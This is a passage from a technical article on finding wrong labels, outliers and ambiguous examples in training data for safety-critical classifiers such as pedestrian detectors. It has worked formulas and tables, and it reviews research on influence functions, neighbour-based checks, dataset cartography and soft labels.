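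The derivation assumes a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, but the loss of a deep network is not convex. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the influence estimates with the effects of retraining. On a small network trained on flower measurements, the correlation between the estimated and actual rankings was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's single hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse. These networks are much smaller than any that would recognise pedestrians.

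Some of the apparent fragility of influence estimates may come from the methods used to check them. Basu and colleagues found that on ImageNet even the effects measured by retraining were noisy. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates. Whether the fault lies in the estimates or in the checks, a builder could not rely on either in a safety argument.

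TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian. It tracks how the loss on a test example changes across versions of the model saved during training. Basu and colleagues accept that it explains the predictions of deep networks well, but that is a different task from finding wrong labels.

A newer method uses gradients without estimating influence. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) computes each example's gradient in the finished model and normalises it to show where training on the example would change the network. The pattern of changes for a mislabelled example resembles that of its true class, even after the network has fitted the wrong label. The check flags an example if its pattern would fit better under the nearest other class. It needs no cut-off, clean data or further training, and takes 14 to 27 seconds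 for 5,000 images on one graphics processor. It suits a company that takes over a trained model and its data but has no record of the earlier epochs.

Li and colleagues tried the method in 31 image and text settings, and in every one it did better than the other scores that use only the final model. Nearly all the examples it flagged were mislabelled. But they describe its estimate of the error rate as a lower bound, so a builder who corrects every flagged label still does not know how many wrong labels are left.

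## How do distances between examples reveal outliers and odd labels?

Checks based on a model's predictions usually need a model that has learned from the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. A builder can avoid this by comparing the examples with one another. An image that resembles nothing else in the dataset may be an outlier. An image may be mislabelled if the images most like it all have a different label.

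### From images to feature vectors

Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison. If a camera moves slightly to the left, almost every pixel in a picture of a pedestrian changes, although the picture still shows the same person. Builders therefore pass each image through a feature extractor, usually a neural network trained for another task, and record the outputs of one of its last layers. These numbers, often several hundred of them, form the image's feature vector. (A table of sensor readings can serve as feature vectors almost as it stands.) A common distance between two vectors a and b depends on the angle between them:

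distance = (1 − a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)) / 2

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions.

The choice of extractor determines which images count as far apart. In *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) tested this by adding unrelated X-ray images, altered copies of existing pictures, and wrong labels to STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Some of their extractors came from DINO, a self-supervised method, meaning it needs no labels. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. The table gives average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall.

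| Extractor | X-rays found | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels on ImageNet | 1.6% | 63.0% |
| DINO, trained on ImageNet | 13.7% | 69.5% |
| DINO, trained on the contaminated STL-10 itself | 27.4% | 24.8% |

The extractor that was best at finding X-rays was the worst at finding wrong labels, so a builder who wants to find both may need two extractors.

### Measuring isolation

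The simplest outlier score is the distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour. This method is global because it compares distances on the same scale throughout the dataset.

*Local outlier factor* (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares an example's surroundings with those of its neighbours. The distance from x to a neighbour o counts as at least o's own k-th neighbour distance, which stops tiny gaps from dominating the result:

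reach(x, o) = max(distance from o to its k-th neighbour, distance from x to o)

The local density of x is one divided by the average reach to its k neighbours, and

LOF(x) = average density of x's neighbours / density of x

A value near 1 means that examples are about as dense around x as around its neighbours, and a value well above 1 means that they are sparser around x.

*Isolation forest* does not measure distances at all. It picks a feature at random, splits the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats this within each part. An unusual example tends to end up alone after few splits. The method builds many such trees, each from a small random sample of the data, and averages the number of splits h(x):

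score = 2^(−average h(x) / c(n))

Here c(n) is the typical number of splits for a sample of n examples, about 10.2 when n is 256. An example that takes four splits on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an example lies from the mean μ, taking into account how the features vary together:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the spread of each feature and the correlations between features. Suppose the height and width of pedestrian cut-outs have a correlation of 0.9. A cut-out two standard deviations above average in both has D = 2.1. One that is two standard deviations above average in height and two below in width has D = 8.9, because tall cut-outs are rarely narrow. If the builders compute μ and Σ separately for each class, the distance shows how unusual an example is for its class. Σ is hard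 to estimate for rare classes. With 512 features, it has 131,328 separate entries, and it has no inverse if the class has fewer examples than features.

### When a global and a local method disagree

Suppose nine pedestrian cut-outs have only two features. Four ordinary walkers lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a fifth cut-out, P, lies at (3, 0). Four wheelchair users lie further away and further apart, at (20, 0), (24, 0), (20, 4) and (24, 4).

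With k = 2, P's neighbours are the walkers at (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 2 and 2.24 away. Its global score is therefore 2.24, whereas each wheelchair user scores 4. For LOF, P's average reach is 2.12, so its density is 1/2.12 = 0.47. Its neighbours have a density of 1, which gives P a LOF of 2.12. The wheelchair users have a density of 0.25, the same as their neighbours, so each has a LOF of 1.

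| Cut-outs | 2nd neighbour distance | LOF, k = 2 | 4th neighbour distance | LOF, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walkers | 1 | 1 | 2 to 3.2 | about 1 |
| P | 2.24 | 2.12 | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| Wheelchair users | 4 | 1 | 17 to 21.4 | 2.6 |

With k = 2, the global method ranks all four wheelchair users above P, while LOF flags only P. With k = 4, LOF ranks the wheelchair users above P, because each has only three others nearby and its fourth neighbour is P, at least 17 away. LOF can therefore miss a small group if the group has more than k members.

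Neither method can show which cut-outs are faulty. P might be a smudged image or a person bending down. The four distant cut-outs might equally have been taken through a cracked lens, in which case the local method with k = 2 would miss all of them.

### What the benchmarks found

In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) ran 14 unsupervised detectors, which use no labelled outliers, on 57 datasets and found none significantly better than the rest. They then planted outliers of known kinds in data modelled on real datasets. LOF was best at finding local outliers, which stray a little from a crowded region, and the k-th neighbour distance was best at finding global ones, which are scattered across the whole range of the data. LOF did poorly on outliers that formed their own cluster. Duplicating each outlier up to six times also lowered the detectors' AUC, by a median of 16%.

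*ADBench* became the standard test, but its mix of datasets favours some methods. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) report in *MacrOData* that it mostly contains global outliers that resemble random noise. Their replacement has 2,446 datasets, and the older detectors rank differently on it. The first column of figures below comes from *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026), which reran the older detectors on 47 of the *ADBench* datasets.

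| Detector | Mean AUC, 47 *ADBench* datasets | Average rank among 14 methods, *MacrOData* (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 76.2% | 9.56 |
| k-th neighbour distance | 72.9% | 6.68 |
| LOF | 65.8% | 6.20 |

Some of this reversal may come from differences in procedure, since Ding and colleagues averaged over many settings of each detector and used another measure of accuracy. OutFormer, a network pretrained to recognise outliers in datasets it has never seen, had the best average rank, 4.84. But in *MacrOData*, every detector can learn from data known to contain no outliers, which someone inspecting a new dataset does not have. Given both benchmarks, the safest approach for that person is to run at least one global and one local method, with several values of k.

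Both benchmarks consist of tables, many with few columns, whereas image feature vectors are long. Distances lose contrast as the number of features grows. If each feature is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two examples has a standard deviation of 84% of its mean with two features, but only 3.7% with 1,000. Every example is then almost equally far from every other, so an example's nearest neighbours are barely closer than the rest. The effect is weaker in real feature vectors because their numbers are correlated, but uninformative features still make detection worse. When Han and colleagues added up to half as many random features as there were original ones, some unsupervised detectors lost up to 10% of their AUC.

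Copies also distort distances. A car waiting at a red light may record one pedestrian in hundreds of nearly identical frames, which then become one another's nearest neighbours and make that person look typical. In *When Identical Rows Disagree*, Deng (2026) examined 690 of the *MacrOData* datasets. Counting each distinct row once, instead of counting every copy, changed a detector's measured AUC by at least five percentage points on 50 to 61 of them, depending on the detector. Deng's remedy is to fit the detector to one row from each set of identical rows. Video frames are rarely exactly identical, so a builder would first have to search for near duplicates.

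### Letting the neighbours vote on a label

The same distances can expose wrong labels. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, assume that an example and its nearest neighbours usually belong to the same true class. Their method, SimiFeat, finds the ten nearest neighbours of each example and counts their recorded labels. The simpler version flags the example if the most common label among them differs from its own. The other version gives a score. If q_j is the share of neighbours labelled j, and y is the example's own label, then

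score = q_y / √(Σ_j q_j²)

A low score suggests that the label may be wrong. For example, an image labelled "cyclist" whose neighbours are four cyclists and six pedestrians scores 0.4/√(0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.55. If the other six neighbours were instead two pedestrians, two vehicles and two pieces of background, the score would be 0.76, because no other class would be as common among the neighbours. SimiFeat then estimates what share of the examples with each label are mislabelled and flags that share, starting with the lowest scores.

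SimiFeat's scoring version reached an F1 score of 83%, compared with 56% for confident learning, on CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by paid online workers, with about 16% of the labels wrong. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.) When both methods used features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, SimiFeat reached 87% and confident learning 70%. Poor features lowered SimiFeat's F1 more than any other choice did. It dropped to 60% with a feature extractor trained on a different set of photographs.

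A vote among more neighbours averages out scattered label errors, but it also brings in more examples of other classes. Zhu and colleagues calculate this trade-off for two classes in which up to 40% of labels are wrong. If 80% of examples share a true class with all five of their nearest neighbours, using 20 neighbours instead raises the vote's guaranteed accuracy only when more than 53% of examples share a true class with all 20.

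### When the neighbours are wrong too

A vote among neighbours works only while most of their labels are correct. Suppose the wrong labels in one region are all the same and occur independently. If 20% of the labels there are wrong, the chance that at least six of an example's ten neighbours carry the wrong label is 0.6%. If 60% are wrong, it is 63%. If annotators have wrongly labelled every scooter rider "vehicle", all ten neighbours share that label and each rider gets a score of 1, the best possible. If one careful annotator had labelled a single rider "pedestrian", SimiFeat would flag that correct label as a mistake.

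Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*. They applied SimiFeat to objects cut out of VOC2012, a collection of everyday photographs, after changing some labels to the next class in a fixed list. People make up 45% of the objects and the next class, "potted plant", is rare, so mislabelled people soon outnumbered real potted plants. F1 peaked when 10% of labels were wrong and then settled at around 60%. With random wrong labels, F1 kept rising, to about 95% when 40% were wrong.

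SimiFeat did badly when errors were rare, as they should be in a safety-critical dataset, because it overestimated how many there were. On a cleaned version of VOC2012 with no planted errors, it flagged between 1,794 and 4,671 of roughly 43,000 objects, depending on the extractor. Reviewers found 63 real problems among all the flagged objects.

The researchers also ran SimiFeat on the KITTI street scenes with five extractors and inspected every flagged object. Together the extractors found 1,195 wrong class labels, but the best single one found only 655. It missed at least 45% of the wrong labels, and probably more, since nobody inspected the objects that no extractor had flagged. Of the 655 errors it found, 589 were in "Don't Care", KITTI's label for regions with ambiguous or unlabelled objects. Among objects labelled "pedestrian" or "cyclist", the same extractor flagged 537, of which seven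 had the wrong class. Running several extractors is an easy way to find more errors, provided someone has time to review the extra flags.

### Auditing image collections

SelfClean, the method that Gröger and colleagues developed, trains its extractor on the very dataset it will inspect, without using the labels. To find images that do not belong, it joins the closest images into clusters and then joins the clusters. The later a small cluster joins a larger one, the more suspicious its members are. For label errors, it compares the distance m₌ to the nearest image with the same label with the distance m≠ to the nearest image with a different one:

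score = m≠² / (m₌² + m≠²)

Suppose a scooter rider labelled "vehicle" is 0.1 from the nearest correctly labelled rider and 0.3 from the nearest other "vehicle". The score is 0.01/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.1, which is suspiciously low. If a second rider mislabelled "vehicle" is added at a distance of 0.05, the first rider's score rises to 0.01/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.8. Two riders with the same wrong label are enough to hide each other's errors here, whereas a vote among ten neighbours would miss the error only if most of the neighbours had that wrong label.

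Gröger and colleagues tested SelfClean on 12 datasets, seeding some of them with errors. With 5% random label errors, its AUC was 99% on X-rays sorted by body part but only 71% on photographs of skin conditions. On naturally occurring errors in ImageNet, its average precision was 8.4%, about twice that of the next best method but still low. The researchers also asked people, including medical experts, to judge the 50 most suspicious images or pairs of images for each of three kinds of problem in four datasets. In nine of these 12 comparisons, the reviewers confirmed significantly more problems among the 50 most suspicious than among 50 chosen at random.

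The skin photograph dataset is small, but the weak result on it also points to a more general danger, which is that an extractor can miss the detail that matters. Self-supervised training often changes the colours of a picture and trains the network to ignore the change. This does little harm when telling dogs from ships, but colour can affect the diagnosis of a skin lesion, and it determines what a traffic light means. In one SelfClean experiment, two older outlier detectors that used ImageNet features had to find heavily blurred photographs in STL-10. Their AUC was about 2%, which means that they rated nearly all the blurred pictures as more typical than the sharp ones. SelfClean with its own DINO features reached 100%. Before trusting an extractor, builders can test it on pairs of images that differ only in a detail that matters for safety and check whether it places them far apart.

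### Rare cases that look like faults

Gröger and colleagues warn that images flagged by SelfClean may be worth keeping, such as those of rare diseases, and advise against treating a flag as a suggestion to remove the image. On the cleaned VOC2012, the extractor that raised the fewest flags placed 63% of them on correctly labelled objects that were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture, the kind of example a car's pedestrian detector needs.

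In 137 of the 690 datasets that Deng examined, at least one outlier in the test set had exactly the same features as a normal training example. No detector that receives only those features can separate the two. The overall effect on accuracy was usually small, and the best achievable AUC was below 90% in only seven datasets, but a detector with a high average score can still miss a dangerous case. A reviewer may still be able to tell the two examples apart using information outside the features, such as the full-size image or the sensor's maintenance log.

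A few labelled outliers can also help. In *ADBench*, most detectors trained with labels for only 1% of the outliers did better than the best unsupervised one. But on local and global outliers, most of them did worse than the best unsupervised method for that type, probably because a few labelled outliers cannot represent all the ways an example can be unusual.

### Different checks catch different errors

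Research on another kind of data shows why a single check is rarely enough. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) study the errors that arise when software collects measurements, such as the electrical and optical properties of crystals, from scientific papers. To measure how many errors each check finds, they created ten artificial collections of about 1,300 records each and made 15% of the records wrong. Because the errors were synthetic and affected measured values, not class labels, the detection rates cannot be applied to a classifier's training data.

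| Check | Share of errors found | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact physical relation between several values | 33% | 99.8% | Many records lack the other values |
| Agreement among reports of the same quantity | 58% | 98% | Useless for values reported only once or twice |
| Prediction by a model that has not seen the record | 72% | 84% | Cannot tell an error from a real anomaly |
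| All checks combined | 81% | 85% | Wrong values that look plausible |

The combined checks found every error in units or scale, but only 55% of values assigned to the wrong material, which was often a similar one. Agreement among reports fails much as neighbour voting does, because once a wrong value has been copied into most of the reports, the correct ones look odd. Checking a value against a physical relation can expose such an error without using any other report. Driving datasets that record speed could use a similar rule. An object labelled "pedestrian" but moving at 80 kilometres an hour has the wrong label, even if its ten nearest neighbours are also all labelled "pedestrian".

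## How can an ambiguous example be told from a wrong label?

When a check flags a label, the label may be wrong, or the input may be too ambiguous for anyone to choose the right class. A reviewer who mistakes an ambiguous example for an error will replace one defensible label with another and count it as a correction. Ambiguity and wrong labels often occur together, because annotators make more mistakes on hard images. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) studies this link by degrading clear inputs, so that researchers know what made each one ambiguous. In one example, noise gradually fills the gaps in a handwritten digit. With enough corruption, another class can become the most plausible, and the original label no longer fits the image.

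### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model, and more or better training data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is in the input, and would remain even for a perfect expert. In *Generating and detecting true ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2023) write P(c | x) for the probability that input x belongs to class c. An input is truly ambiguous if P(c | x) is above zero for more than one class. A label is clearly wrong if P(c | x) is zero for the recorded class, and an input is invalid if no class applies to it. These definitions don't depend on a particular model.

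Their medical example is a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If few training images show an implant, the system may mistake a patient's implant for something relevant to the diagnosis. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a human expert can label the image. If the scan doesn't show the detail the diagnosis depends on, the expert can't supply it either.

A single probability does not distinguish an ambiguous example from an unfamiliar one. Suppose a detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 for two cropped images. One shows a dark shape eighty metres away, and half of all such shapes turn out to be pedestrians. The other shows a wheelchair user at night, whom any person would recognise, but the model has seen very few similar images. Training on more pictures of wheelchair users should move the probability for that image towards 1, while training on more pictures of distant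 shapes would leave the probability for the dark shape at 0.5.

Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images for which a standard classifier's probabilities had the highest entropy, and judged only 18 to be potentially ambiguous. Some of the others were invalid, and some were ordinary digits that the model had failed to recognise. The researchers acknowledge that their selection was subjective, but treating high entropy as a sign of ambiguity would have been wrong for most of these images.

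### Mapping examples by their training history

As in the search for wrong labels, the history of a probability during training gives more to go on than its final value. Let p_e be the probability that the model gives the recorded class after epoch e, with E epochs in all. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, place each example on a map with two coordinates:

confidence μ = (1/E) Σ_e p_e

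variability σ = √((1/E) Σ_e (p_e − μ)²)

"Dataset Cartography" calls examples easy to learn when confidence is high and variability is low, hard to learn when both are low, and ambiguous when variability is high.

Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, keep the confidence but replace the variability with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which they also call data uncertainty:

data uncertainty v = (1/E) Σ_e p_e(1 − p_e)

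Each term is largest, at 0.25, when the probability is 0.5, and is zero when the probability is 0 or 1. The two measures are related by σ² + v = μ(1 − μ). When the average probability μ is 0.5, they therefore sum to 0.25, but the split between σ², which Seedat and colleagues treat as epistemic, and v can vary. Two of the invented histories below have this average.

| Image and recorded label | Probability of recorded class, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Data uncertainty |
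|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pedestrian, "pedestrian" | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Distant shape, "pedestrian" | 0.50, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Clear pedestrian, "background" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Wheelchair user at night, "pedestrian" | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The clear pedestrian with the right label is easy on both maps. The clear pedestrian labelled "background" has low confidence, low variability and low data uncertainty, so it is probably mislabelled. The two maps place the distant shape differently. It is the only image in the table that nobody can classify, but dataset cartography does not count it as ambiguous because its probability hardly changes. Seedat and colleagues' main objection to this older method is that a probability that stays at exactly 0.5 has zero variability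 but the highest possible data uncertainty.

Data-IQ classes an example as easy or hard only if its data uncertainty is below the dataset's median. Such an example is easy if its confidence reaches an upper threshold and hard if its confidence is at or below a lower one. All other examples are ambiguous. With thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25, the images of the wheelchair user and the distant shape are both ambiguous, so a builder has to compare their confidence and uncertainty values to tell them apart. The size of the ambiguous group also means little, because the published rule puts at least half of any dataset in it. However, the researchers report synthetic datasets with up to 70% easy examples, so they apparently used another cut-off there.

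A deeper limit is that v is calculated from a model's probabilities. If the model never learned to recognise the wheelchair user and its output stayed near 0.5 throughout training, that image would have the same coordinates as the distant shape. Seedat and colleagues found that their measure ranked examples more consistently across models than other methods did, on all four sets of medical records they tried. This consistency is reassuring, but models trained on the same data can all be affected by the same gap in that data.

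### What the regions contain

To test whether mislabelled examples gather in the low-confidence corner, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options each. After retraining, the flipped examples had moved towards low confidence. A simple classifier using only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly, while one using only variability reached an F1 of 70%.

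The results were less clear on real data. The researchers ran the classifier on the original labels and re-annotated a sample without seeing those labels. Of the WinoGrande examples the classifier had flagged, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of those it had not flagged. For SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. Flagged examples are therefore worth reviewing, but these percentages count mislabelled and ambiguous examples together, so they don't show how many of the flagged labels were wrong.

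Several people had labelled each example in part of SNLI, so the researchers could compare the map with human disagreement. Annotators agreed most where the model's confidence was high and often disagreed where it was low. Variability added little information about disagreement beyond what confidence already gave. The region that dataset cartography calls ambiguous is therefore ambiguous for the model but not necessarily for people, and many of the examples people disagree on lie in the same low-confidence region as the wrong labels.

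A model can also have low confidence in a correct label when the outcome is unexpected. In the medical records that Seedat and colleagues studied, the hard group consisted of severely ill patients who survived and less ill patients who died. Their labels recorded what had happened, so changing them would have erased the outcomes that the usual signs fail to predict. The researchers recommend that experts check the findings.

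"Ambiguous" means different things in the two methods. High variability picks out examples that the model is still learning, while high data uncertainty picks out examples whose labels the available features may never determine. Experiments with the two methods seem to support opposite policies, the first favouring training on ambiguous examples and the second favouring removing them. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a language model on only the third of WinoGrande with the highest variability, and it scored 87.6% on a related test from another source, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on everything. Seedat and colleagues trained on prostate cancer patients in the United States and tested on patients in the United Kingdom, then did the reverse, and performance improved steadily as they removed ambiguous patients. The experiments also used different kinds of data, sentences in the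 first and patient records in the second. Before acting on a tool's list of ambiguous examples, a builder needs to know which kind of ambiguity it measures.

Seedat and colleagues also found that, in records of seriously ill hospital patients, the share of ambiguous examples fell as they added informative features. Adding more patients did not reduce the share and could increase it, because a larger dataset contains more pairs of patients with similar features and different outcomes.

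### Asking several annotators

Repeated annotation gives more direct evidence than a training history. For the cut-out that seven of 11 annotators call a pedestrian and four a cyclist, a model can train on the soft label of 0.64 and 0.36 with a cross-entropy that covers every class:

loss = −Σ_k s_k log q_k

Here s_k is the share of annotators who chose class k, and q_k is the model's probability for that class. The usual alternative is to take a majority vote and train on "pedestrian" alone.

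| Model's probabilities, pedestrian and cyclist | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.64 and 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.68 |

If the model is trained on the majority label, its loss keeps falling as it approaches certainty that the image shows a pedestrian, even though four of the 11 annotators saw a cyclist. The soft label gives the lowest loss when the model's probabilities match the annotators' shares. If the training software accepts only one label per image, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a way to cycle through the individual annotators' labels from one epoch to the next. Here, the label would be "pedestrian" in seven of every 11 epochs and "cyclist" in the other four, which gives the same expected training objective as the soft label.

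Eleven answers are still a small sample. If people in general were evenly divided over the image, 11 of them would split seven to four or more unevenly about 55% of the time. The strict definition of true ambiguity also needs to allow for some error, because one annotator's misclick is enough to give a second class a share above zero.

The annotators' answers can also be used to assess the label already in the dataset. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, define a score for this:

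label uncertainty = 1 − share choosing the recorded class + largest share choosing any other class

The score is 0 if every annotator agrees with the recorded label, 1 if another class is just as popular, and 2 if every annotator chooses the same different class. The seven-to-four image scores 0.73 if its recorded label is "pedestrian", 1.27 if it is "cyclist" and 1.64 if it is "vehicle". Only "vehicle" is a plain error, because none of the 11 annotators chose it. The score cannot detect a mistake that all the annotators make.

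Zhang and Evans could calculate this for CIFAR-10 because Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had already collected 511,400 judgements of its 10,000 test images from online workers, about 51 per image. Peterson's group published the judgements as CIFAR-10H in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They also trained eight kinds of network on these images, once with soft labels based on the judgements and once with the original labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on pictures of less typical members of the classes, such as zebras for "horse". More usefully for safety, networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

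Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H to check whether confident learning finds the images that people find doubtful. They trained a network on the CIFAR-10 training set, then applied confident learning to pick out likely label errors in the test set. More than 30% of these likely errors had a label uncertainty of zero, meaning that every annotator had chosen the recorded class. The researchers counted an image as uncertain if its label uncertainty was above 0.5, and fewer than a quarter of the flagged images met that threshold, however many they flagged. A model's disagreement with a label is therefore poor evidence that people would disagree about the label.

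### Should ambiguous pedestrians stay in the training set?

In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of removing ambiguous examples of people from a driving dataset. They say some people are ambiguous because they are blurred, far away or partly hidden, and others because they fall between two definitions, such as a cyclist waiting at a traffic light. A common rule counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian, but the feet are not always visible.

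Their measure starts from a single question, whether the object is a human being, which annotators can answer with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". If γ is the share who answer yes or no, then

ambiguity = 1 − γ × 2 × |yes / (yes + no) − ½|

Seven "yes" and four "no" answers give an ambiguity of 0.73. Five "yes" and six "can't tell" answers give 0.55, even though nobody answered "no". If everyone answers "can't tell", the ambiguity is 1. The question doesn't capture every kind of ambiguity, since someone who is obviously human but could be either a pedestrian or a cyclist scores zero.

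Schwirten and colleagues used EuroCity Persons, a large set of street scenes with one label per object. They took the shares of answers from a model trained to predict how annotators would respond, rather than collecting new answers. The model's developers had found it accurate on this dataset. Schwirten and colleagues then trained one pedestrian detector on all the data and another without the objects whose ambiguity was 0.65 or more, and tested both on the dataset's published validation images.

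Pruning improved the benchmark's main score, which combines missed pedestrians and false alarms, on every subset except heavily hidden people. Precision and F1 also rose. When the researchers inspected the detector's mistakes, they confirmed that ambiguous training examples had contributed to false alarms. But recall fell slightly in every test, and most for the hidden people. This is because ambiguous objects are disproportionately hidden, so pruning left fewer examples of people behind parked cars and other obstacles.

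Schwirten and colleagues recommend pruning even for safety-critical uses, once builders have clarified the labelling rules and checked what pruning would remove. They suggest collecting more data or artificially varying the images could make up for lost variety. Their results are a reason for more caution. A false alarm may make a car brake unnecessarily, but lower recall means that it fails to detect more people, and F1 can improve even when recall falls. The evidence also comes from one detector, one dataset and estimated answers.

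Soft labels, which record the spread of annotators' answers, can keep the image of the hidden person in the training set without training the model to be certain about it. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. On three datasets of images and text, models trained on soft labels were at least as accurate as those trained on majority labels, and their probabilities were on average 32% closer to the annotators'. They were also more uncertain about the examples that people found uncertain, which could let a car slow down for a shape it can't confidently identify.

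Some of that benefit might come from correcting old labels, since new annotations often both fix wrong labels and record ambiguity. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects by training on the original labels, then on the new majority labels, then on the full soft labels. For ordinary MNIST digits, the new majority labels made almost no difference. For a set of deliberately ambiguous digits, switching from majority to soft labels added another 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy.

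These experiments compare soft labels with single labels, while Schwirten and colleagues compare removal with single labels. None of them compares soft labels with removal on the same hidden pedestrians, which is the comparison a carmaker needs. Until someone runs it, keeping the examples is the safer default, because the known harm from removal affects people who are already hard to see. Soft labels require extra annotation, which has begun for some driving datasets. But they are the wrong remedy where a clearer rule would end the disagreement, as it would for a cyclist in plain view with one foot on the ground.

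### When the input leaves out what the label records

An example can be ambiguous to the classifier even when people labelled it correctly and without doubt, because they knew something that the classifier's input does not contain. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The record is part of the task*, using repairs of a cockpit display unit at GE Aerospace, an aircraft engine and equipment maker. The classifier had to predict whether the workshop replaced the first of two assemblies, the second, both or neither. The labels came from parts transactions, not from anyone's reading of the text.

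Each of the 5,792 repairs had three written accounts. The first was the customer's complaint, such as that the display blanks intermittently in flight. The second was the technician's diagnosis, such as a fault in the processor assembly, and the third described the repair. The researchers trained the same kind of model separately on each type of account, with the same labels and the same held-out repairs. They scored each model by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of the four classes.

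| Text given to the classifier | When someone writes it | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's fault report | Before the workshop sees the unit | 0.327 |
| Technician's report | After diagnosis | 0.783 |
| Repair description | During or after the repair | 0.910 |

The gap between the customer's and the technician's text was 0.456, whereas changing the model made a difference of at most 0.092 in the researchers' tests. Missing information does not explain the whole gap, because the accounts also differ in author, length and wording, but a customer cannot report the result of a diagnosis that nobody has made yet.

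Suppose two customers return units with the same complaint, and the workshop replaces the processor in one and nothing in the other. Both labels are correct. The examples are ambiguous because, given only the complaint, P(c | x) is above zero for at least two classes. A check based on predictions or neighbours may well flag one of them, but changing its label to match the other would make a true repair record false and would not make the next such complaint easier to classify. Collecting more complaints of the same kind would not help either. The builders have to give the classifier better information at the time of the decision, or accept a prediction that spreads its probability over several classes.

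In two public collections, model performance also depended on which text about an incident or defect was used. NASA's aviation safety reports sometimes include a second person's account of the same incident. Models trained on the main accounts had a macro-F1 0.165 to 0.187 lower when tested on the second accounts. The drop was about 0.55 for second accounts under 25 words and roughly zero for those over 150, which suggests that the short ones left out what the label depended on. In US vehicle recalls, where the task is to name the defective component, the manufacturer's summary of the defect gave a macro-F1 0.115 higher than its description of the consequences and 0.148 higher than its description of the remedy. The three texts are similar in length but serve different purposes.

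The researchers also audited all 168 technicians' reports that the model had misclassified in an earlier test set of 1,279. GE maintenance engineers, working with an academic, compared each report's text with its parts transaction and the model's prediction.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fits the text, but the transaction disagrees | 126 | 75% |
| Text supports the label, and the model was wrong | 35 | 21% |
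| Fault outside the four classes | 7 | 4% |

In 61 of the 126 inconsistent records, the technician reported a faulty part but the workshop had issued no corresponding part. In another, the text described a faulty processor card and a damaged key panel, but the transaction listed only the key panel. The label records what the workshop replaced, which can differ from what was broken for good or bad reasons, so these 126 records are not necessarily label errors. The transaction might be incomplete, the technician might have been mistaken, or a part might have passed a later test, and nobody can tell which from the text alone.

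The auditors looked only at misclassified records, so the 75% doesn't estimate how often text and transaction conflict in general. They also saw the model's prediction alongside the label, which may have swayed them towards the prediction. The researchers call the audit exploratory and recorded no measure of agreement between auditors.

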